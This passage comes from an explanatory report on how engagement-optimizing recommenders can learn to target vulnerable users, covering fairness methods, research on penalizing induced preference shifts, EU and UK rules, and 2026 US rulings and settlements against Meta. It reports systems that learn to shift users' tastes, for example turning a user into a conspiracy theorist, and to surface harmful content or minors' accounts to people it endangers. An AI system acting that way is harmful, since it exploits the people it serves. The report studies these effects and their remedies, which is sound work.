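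Changes in the feed support the researchers' explanation that the recommender learned from users' reactions to the clips. The share of recommendations for videos about games rose by about 4%, and the share for anime by about 2%, while the share for books fell by 2.4%. Categories popular with fans of celebrity content tended to gain the most, and these shifts continued after the promotion ended. Live-stream viewing, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, stayed the same.

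After the reminders, users became more likely to watch recommended videos of almost every kind. This fits better recommendations more closely than it fits the reminders working as advertisements for celebrities, which should have especially increased how often users watched the celebrity-related videos in their feeds. However, Luo and colleagues could not rule out that the celebrities made people like the whole app more. As they expected, the estimated changes were largest for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, but the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance.

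The experiment did not measure sleep or wellbeing, so it doesn't show that the extra viewing harmed anyone. A platform might avoid such side effects by showing reminders outside the feed or by leaving users' reactions to reminders out of its training data, but Luo and colleagues tested neither. Their results also don't show whether demoting harmful videos could backfire.

### Time limits and fresh starts

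Some recent changes limit how long people use a feed. In August 2026, Meta agreed to change Instagram and Facebook for young users in a settlement with 52 attorneys general, according to ABC13 Houston's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta Settles Child Exploitation For $17.1B, Structural Remedies Too* (2026) reports that the changes include a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Stonelake, a former Meta director, also lists fewer notifications, stronger age checks and the option of a chronological feed in *Statement on Meta's Landmark Settlement with the US Government* (2026).

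Meta has six months to comply (Rijo, 2026, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*), so it is too early to measure the effects. A time limit reduces the number of harmful posts a heavy user sees but not the share of the feed that is harmful. The night block would also stop the recommender from using late-night activity as a signal about teenagers who complied, although activity just before midnight might replace it. A chronological feed would still show posts from accounts that the ranked feed had led someone to follow.

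TikTok's option to reset the feed could help someone like Luis, the student in Manila whose feed stayed sad after his mood had lifted. It would help less if he still tended to linger on sad videos, since in Amnesty International's French test, new accounts' feeds filled with mental-health videos after only 20 minutes of such lingering.

### Holding delivery close to the eligible audience

A platform can limit how much the people who see an ad differ from the people eligible to see it. Meta's Variance Reduction System does this for housing, job and credit ads in the United States. According to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), the company built the system after a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice and launched it for housing ads in early 2023.

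The system compares two numbers for each group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ad impressions that the eligible audience received from any advertiser in the previous 30 days. The delivery ratio is its share of impressions of the ad in question. The gap between them, which the settlement calls variance, is

variance = ½ Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

summed over the groups. If men and women each account for half of the eligible impressions but men receive only 40% of an ad's impressions, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience.

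While the ad runs, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular viewers to reduce the variance. Users report their own sex, and Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes. The part that adjusts the bid receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance, but not the viewer's sex or estimated race. It learns which adjustment tends to reduce the variance. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if this works, the effect is no different from using sex and race directly. The kinds of proxies that can cause a skew can therefore also help correct it.

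The settlement sets the share of housing ads that must stay below each limit. Guidehouse's *Meta VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by the consultancy that reviews Meta's compliance, confirmed that Meta met every target between May and August 2024. These are the results for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

| Limit on variance | Ads that had to meet it | Ads that met it |
|---|---|---|
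| Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse calculated these percentages from totals that Meta supplied and used artificial data to check how Meta produced those totals. In an independent test, Imana and colleagues bought 36 pairs of identical ads and declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. The ads were for products and services such as university courses and golf, because leaving a real housing ad undeclared would have broken Meta's rules.

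Without the system, variance exceeded 10% in all 18 tests of race. With it, variance was below 10% in every test and below 5% in 15. The researchers had to estimate the eligible ratio by averaging the results of the ads run with the system on, which makes those ads look closer to the target. But the raw figures also show a clear effect. Black users received 60–65% of impressions of a hair-product ad without the system and 43–44% with it.

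On average, ads with Meta's system on reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per person reached. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it, a result known as levelling down. Imana and colleagues tested another method, which splits an ad's budget between groups. It reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less.

The system also had less effect on job and credit ads, for which the settlement did not require it. When the researchers declared the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, Black users still received 55–60% of its impressions. This result comes from one ad, which they repeated with three audiences.

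Imana and colleagues also criticize the settlement's measure. It counts impressions instead of people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero. It also weights all ads equally. Using data on political ads, they calculated that a company could leave out the largest 19% of ads, which account for 79% of impressions, and still meet the 10% limit for race. They present this as a loophole and do not report that Meta has used it. The Justice Department said court oversight of the system would run until 27 June 2026.

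### Could a limit on skew protect gamblers?

Even if Meta knew who was at risk of problem gambling, the housing limits could miss strong targeting of so small a group. In the original gambling example, people at risk made up 1% of the eligible audience and 10.8% of those who got the gambling ad. If everyone sees the same number of ads, the variance is

½(|1% − 10.8%| + |99% − 89.2%|) = 9.8%

which is within the 10% limit, although people at risk were twelve times as likely as others to see the ad. A limit on the ratio between the groups' chances of seeing it would catch this. Levelling down would be welcome here, because the aim is for fewer people at risk to see the ad. Equal delivery could also mean showing the ad to more people who are not at risk, which would not help those who are.

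Strümke and colleagues doubt that existing fairness methods would be enough. Most of these methods compare how often groups receive something desirable, such as a job interview, and they need a clear definition of each group. The law lists protected groups, but many mental health conditions have no agreed set of features that a computer could use. They also say that the usual corrections work for small differences and would fail if the people a system targeted were mostly vulnerable. This objection is easier to answer than the one about defining groups, because they did not test it and Meta's system has corrected fairly large differences by race.

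Protecting vulnerable people individually therefore requires inferring who they are, but even a poor prediction could be useful. If a platform stopped showing gambling ads to everyone flagged by the weak model in the earlier calculation, it would protect 280 of the 1,000 affected people, while the 9,900 others it flagged would lose only some betting offers.

But someone could use such a list to exploit people, and it could also lead to interventions they never agreed to. Strümke and colleagues cite Facebook's suicide-prevention tools, which by 2023 had existed for more than ten years, as an example of using such models to help. They object that nobody has democratically agreed on when such interventions are desirable, and that Facebook users may not really have chosen to have their data used this way. A cap for everyone avoids this dilemma but is less precise, since it removes items that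 most people could watch safely.

### Penalizing changes in preferences

Researchers have tried to remove the incentive for user tampering from recommenders that plan ahead. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose testing a recommender for unwanted influence before release. They train a model on past recommendations and choices to infer what users like and how their tastes change, then simulate how those tastes would develop under the new recommender.

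During training, the usual reward for engagement gains two extra terms:

reward = r(current tastes) + ν₁ r(starting tastes) + ν₂ r(natural tastes)

Here r measures how well the item a user chose fits a given set of tastes, and the weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the extra terms. "Natural tastes" are those the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random. A recommender that turns a cooking fan into a conspiracy theorist may score well on the first term but will score badly on the other two.

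Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose tastes drifted towards the ones that were easiest to satisfy. The table shows total scores over a session.

| Recommender | Fit with current tastes (engagement) | Fit with starting tastes | Fit with natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no extra terms | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no extra terms | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
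| Long-horizon, with extra terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The change reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%, to slightly below the one-step recommender's. Results were similar when the recommender trained only on the learned model of users, as a real platform would have to do. The recommender was trained partly to maximize the measures in the last two columns, so the gains there show that the training worked but don't show that users were better off.

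The method assumes that designers know how tastes lead to choices. That assumption is weakest for people who click compulsively, because the model would treat their compulsion as a taste. Random recommendations are also only a rough stand-in for life without a recommender. If a man already has a gambling problem when he joins, the term for starting tastes rewards the recommender for continuing to serve his taste for betting, even as he tries to stop.

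### Removing the reward for changing people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from the routes by which a recommendation can earn clicks:

recommendation → clicks

recommendation → user's preferences → later clicks

They want the system to get credit for the first route but not the second. To do this, they calculate the reward as if the user's preferences had developed the way they would have after some default recommendation. The system chooses a recommendation a to maximize

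U(a, Z_ā)

where U is total reward, ā is the default recommendation and Z_ā is the preferences that would have followed from it. Changing the user's actual preferences does not change Z_ā, so the system gains nothing by doing so.

For example, an ordinary long-horizon system would turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist, accepting an initial loss of 100 points for later gains. Under the new objective, the system loses 100 points every time it shows him a conspiracy theory, because recommendations are scored against the tastes he would have if the system had not influenced him. The system could still respond if Bob became interested in conspiracy theories on his own, whereas one that always used his original tastes could not.

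Farquhar and colleagues tested three versions in the toy news recommender that Krueger and colleagues built. All three slowed the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But interests kept drifting, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift.

The method therefore makes users safe only if their preferences are stable, which Farquhar and colleagues define as unlikely to be harmed by accident when a system has no incentive to change them. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable. A gambling addiction may not be, if ordinary exposure to betting is enough to worsen it. A platform also cannot learn Z_ā from experiments once effects extend beyond one step, because it never sees how the same person would have developed under different recommendations,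 so it has to rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

Both methods reduce the incentive to make people vulnerable, but not the incentive to exploit existing vulnerabilities. In the gambling example, people at risk click on the ad 12% of the time before the system has changed anything about them. A path-specific objective would treat that click rate as given, and the gambling ad would still win the late-night slots.

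## What laws and courts require

Nobody in the Las Vegas example means harm, so a law that punished only deliberate exploitation would not cover learned targeting. The main European rules and the American rulings of 2026 mostly do not require intent to exploit. But several require proof of harm, or of a link between the harm and the company's design, and either can be harder to prove than intent.

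### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act comes closest to describing the hypothesis. It bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban covers only systems that have "the objective, or the effect," of materially distorting a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It has applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

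The words "or the effect" mean that a regulator doesn't have to prove what the company intended, and the Act's preamble confirms that intent to cause significant harm isn't required. An engagement optimizer fits the Act's definition of an AI system, which includes software that infers from its inputs how to generate recommendations.

The other conditions are harder to meet. The Act covers only the vulnerabilities it lists. A 13-year-old qualifies by age, but someone with depression, anorexia or a gambling problem would probably have to qualify as disabled. The Act borrows a definition of disability that requires a long-term impairment. Bipolar disorder could meet that definition, but a low mood after a break-up could not, although a feed can respond to either.

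The regulator must also show distortion, which the Act's neighbouring ban on manipulation describes as impairing people's ability to make an informed decision so much that they make one they otherwise would not have made. That is difficult to show for a woman with anorexia who would have watched some dieting videos anyway. The preamble does count harm that accumulates over time, which helps the regulator because no single video is likely to do serious damage.

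The word "exploit" may also make intent relevant. Examples in the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 include a game that learns each child's behaviour and uses unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play, and an algorithm that directs ads for predatory loans to people in poor postcodes. But under the guidelines, a system that accidentally disadvantages poor people through biased training data is not automatically treated as exploiting them. A company that knows about the likely harm and fails to correct it may still break the rule. If regulators applied the same reasoning to health, a platform could be safer not knowing what its recommender had learned, unless another law required it to find out.

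A recommender could therefore fall under the ban, and the strongest case would probably concern children. The ban would be harder to apply to lawful gambling ads, because the preamble says that common and legitimate advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

### A duty to look for the harm

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks arising from their design and algorithms, including "actual or foreseeable" negative effects on minors, public health and people's mental wellbeing. They must then take reasonable measures to reduce those risks, for example by adapting their recommenders. Platforms that don't comply can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

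These duties cover learned targeting better than the AI Act's ban does, because a platform can break them even if it intended no harm and nobody proves that a particular user was harmed. A company that had done an internal study like Meta's of teenagers who felt bad about their bodies could hardly call the risk unforeseeable. However, platforms assess their own risks first, and an assessment based on average exposure could miss harm concentrated among a few users.

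In February 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act. It named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalized recommender, and said TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users, including minors and vulnerable adults. It also said TikTok would need to change the basic design of the service. TikTok rejected the finding, which was not a final decision. In May 2024, the Commission had opened proceedings against Meta over similar concerns about Facebook and Instagram, including the risk that their algorithms draw children into "rabbit holes".

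The Act also bars platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health data, and from showing minors any ads based on profiling. Platforms must give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security, and the largest must offer everyone a feed that does not use profiling.

It is unclear whether the ban on sensitive data covers proxies. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU Court of Justice held that sensitive data is protected whether or not a company is trying to obtain it. A record of visits to a depression forum could therefore count as health data even if the platform only wanted clicks. Late-night use probably would not count as data about a gambling problem, since most people who stay up late don't have one. The ban covers only ads, so it would not stop a feed from recommending dieting videos.

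Legal tests that ignore intent don't always favour the user. In the Sky Bet case, the English Court of Appeal judged consent objectively, so the customer's own vulnerability was irrelevant too.

### Fixed rules for feeds and gambling ads

Some rules restrict what a system may show, regardless of intent. In the UK, the regulator Ofcom's codes for protecting children under the Online Safety Act took effect in July 2025. Under the codes, services whose recommenders pose a significant risk should keep content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds, and give other harmful content, such as violent material, less prominence. These measures apply whether or not the recommender has learned that a particular child lingers on such posts.

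Ofcom has also proposed that platforms measure safety while they test changes to a recommender, as Burnat and Davidson report. This could reveal a harmful effect before a new version reaches everyone. But the codes protect only children, so they don't help adults with an eating disorder.

According to the University of Cambridge, Ireland's Gambling Regulation Act 2024 will limit gambling ads on social media to users who follow a licensed gambling operator, once its advertising provisions take effect. Meta's delivery system could then no longer pick out likely gamblers among people who have never followed one.

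Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 of 100,000 adults are at risk of problem gambling, and that half of them follow a bookmaker, compared with 5% of everyone else. Under the rule, only 5,450 people could receive the ads, and 500 of the people at risk could not. But those at risk would still be ten times as likely as others to be eligible, and the platform could keep learning which followers respond most. People trying to stop gambling could block the ads completely by unfollowing every bookmaker.

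### A public nuisance in New Mexico

The American cases rely on older and broader laws. The most detailed ruling is the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued on 6 August in the state's lawsuit against Meta. In March, a jury in the same case found 75,000 violations of consumer-protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. The verdict concerned what Meta had told the public. To count violations, the jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 used the platforms because they did not know the risks.

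Judge Bryan Biedscheid then ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public. He found a nuisance under both New Mexico's nuisance statute and its common law, which judges have developed through past cases. Only the statute requires the defendant to have acted "knowingly". He compared the platforms to a factory and the harm to children to its pollution.

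The state of New Mexico did not have to show that anyone at Meta wanted teenagers to become ill. The court held that the platforms' "purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that damage teenagers' health and safety, and that more anxiety, depression and lost sleep were a "highly probable result". As evidence that Meta knew of the danger, the judge cited a 2018 internal report that called features such as autoplay and endless scroll "addictive-like", and a 2020 presentation that described teenagers as very vulnerable to novelty and reward.

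The same reasoning could apply to learned targeting. A company that optimizes for engagement, knowing this will probably harm vulnerable people, would not escape liability because no engineer had singled them out. Arguing that those people were already unwell would not help either. When Meta pointed to the many other threats to young people's mental health in New Mexico, the judge cited the "eggshell plaintiff" rule, under which a defendant is fully responsible even if the injured person was unusually easy to hurt.

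A public nuisance must affect a considerable number of people or the interests of the community. The judge relied on evidence about tens of thousands of children and about overloaded schools, hospitals and police. A state that sued over casino ads shown to a small number of compulsive gamblers might find such a widespread effect harder to prove.

### What the court found about recommendations

The New Mexico court found that Meta's recommendation algorithms can create "harmful feedback loops". It quoted a June 2023 Meta presentation as saying that "[t]een ranking is especially driven by engagement terms." Neither point shows that the algorithms treat a depressed teenager differently from another teenager with the same viewing habits.

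The court's most specific finding about recommendations is that the algorithms recommended children's accounts to adult sexual predators if they predicted that doing so would produce engagement. In a 2019 test, Meta found that users who followed minors' accounts received recommendations for similar accounts. An internal document from the same month reported that teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who interacted inappropriately with children. An employee wrote in 2020 that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules.

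This resembles learned targeting, because a system that only followed its users' interests put vulnerable people in danger. But here the vulnerable person is the one recommended, and the system learns from the predator's behaviour. The ruling also gives no baseline for the 26% figure. If teenagers made up a quarter of the accounts recommended to everyone, the figure would show a serious danger, but not that the system recommended teenagers to predators at a higher rate than to other users.

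### Why the judge left the ranking alone

The New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for treatment, screening and education, and to change several features for users under 18 in the state. The obligations last five years.

| Feature | Order for users under 18 |
|---|---|
| Push notifications | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours, with exceptions such as messages from people they know |
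| "Like" counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees to show them |
| Total use | No more than 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined |
| Recommending their accounts to unconnected adults | Banned |
| Autoplay and infinite scroll | No change |
| Ranking of posts | No change |

The judge agreed that algorithmic recommendations contribute to compulsive use, but granted "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms." He considered the state's requests too vague to measure and too disruptive to Meta's business. They would also have applied only to Meta, although its competitors use similar systems, and would probably have violated the constitutional right to free speech and the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

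Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist testifying as an expert on social media algorithms, told the judge that Meta could ask users more often what they value, give less weight to impulsive behaviour and measure value over longer periods. The judge instead ordered Meta to show new teenage users information screens during their first 30 days, on subjects including rabbit holes and how to reset the algorithm. The screens help only if teenagers recognize the problem and act on it, which compulsive viewers may struggle to do.

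The ban on recommending minors' accounts to unconnected adults restricts what a recommender may show, even though the judge left the algorithm's design alone. The ban is precise enough for anyone with the recommendation records to check compliance, unlike a request to make the feed healthier. To limit dieting videos, a state would have to define them almost as precisely, and courts may treat a limit on posts as a limit on speech.

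*New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Meta has no deadline for introducing the changes and has said it will appeal.

### Immunity and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Meta argued that this blocked New Mexico's nuisance claim. The New Mexico Department of Justice explains that its complaint deliberately targeted Meta's own conduct "in designing and maintaining its products" rather than its role as a publisher. The judge accepted the distinction, so Section 230 did not protect Meta from liability. When he turned to remedies, however, he declined to order changes to the ranking algorithm, partly because he concluded that they would alter how users' posts appear and so conflict with Section 230.

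The precedents the judge cited included *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court case about a ten-year-old girl who died after trying a "Blackout Challenge." TikTok's algorithm had promoted a video of the challenge to her. The court held that the algorithm's selection was TikTok's own expressive activity, so Section 230, which covers only other people's content, did not apply. If ranking is a company's own expression, however, the First Amendment may protect it from regulation.

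In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts according to its own content standards as protected expression, but it expressly did not decide about feeds that respond only to how users behave online. A pure engagement optimizer is such a feed. The lack of human judgement about what it shows makes intent hard to prove, but might also weaken the company's claim to free speech protection. Real feeds combine predicted engagement with content rules, so companies can argue that theirs are different from a pure engagement optimizer.

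### Whether social media caused the harm

Meta's third defence was that nobody had proved that social media causes mental health problems. Three of its experts testified that scientific studies do not definitively establish this. The New Mexico court considered their approach too restrictive and preferred the state's experts, who had weighed surveys, longitudinal studies, experiments and clinical experience together.

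One of them, Zachary Ward, estimated that 26% of young people in New Mexico with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media. For disordered eating among middle-school pupils, his figure was 40%. Such estimates are called attributable fractions, and a common formula for them is

attributable fraction = p(R − 1) / [1 + p(R − 1)]

where p is the share of people exposed and R is how many times as likely the exposure makes them to have the condition. In a 2023 state survey, students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely than less frequent users to have symptoms of depression. If half of all students used it that often, and the whole difference were causal, 15% of depression would be due to frequent use. If depressed students also turned to their phones more, and the true effect were only 10%, the fraction would fall to 5%. Ward adjusted for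 the other influences recorded in the survey, but a survey taken at one time cannot show which came first.

Even if Ward's figures are right, they measure the effect of social media as a whole, including bullying, lost sleep and comparison with friends, so they don't show how much of the harm comes from personalized recommendations. The judge did not need to separate these causes because it was enough that Meta's platforms contributed substantially to the harm, but anyone making a claim about learned targeting alone would have to separate them.

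### Verdicts and settlements elsewhere

In the first case by an individual to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Negligence means failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk, and it does not require intent to harm. A judge later refused to overturn the verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports. The plaintiffs in these cases say the companies designed their platforms to encourage compulsive use through features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. The companies deny this. The award compensated one user and did not change how either platform ranks posts.

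Later test cases have ended without a verdict. A Kentucky school district that wanted more than $60 million for a 15-year mental health programme settled with Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube in May, according to Fortune (2026). The parties had chosen its case from about 1,200 similar ones. The second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection in early November, when Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled with both plaintiffs (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). These settlements leave courts without a ruling on whether a recommender's effects alone can make a company liable.

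The largest settlement ended a trial in Oakland in which four states had challenged Meta's recommendation systems, infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications (Sataua, 2026, *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates*). It also set the two-hour daily limit for teenagers. On 26 August, Meta agreed to pay between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion, according to New Jersey figures reported by Rijo. New Mexico and Florida did not take part, and the agreement does not resolve the lawsuits by individuals and school districts.

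Of the changes Meta accepted, the one most closely related to ranking is an option to turn off personalized recommendations. Meta says teenagers will be able to make a feed without them the default, and parents will be able to require it. The ranking stays the same for everyone else. Larry Magid, an online-safety advocate who advises Meta, told Sataua that he had tried a chronological feed on Facebook, found it boring and gone back. Teenagers whose feeds hold their attention most strongly may be even less likely to switch.

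The settlement also requires an independent auditor with "expansive access to information and resources", who may communicate with the attorneys general, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). The New Mexico judge had refused to appoint a monitor because the state had not defined what the monitor would measure. An auditor with enough access could compare what Meta's models predict for struggling teenagers with what they predict for other teenagers who have the same visible interests. Outside researchers have not been able to make this comparison.
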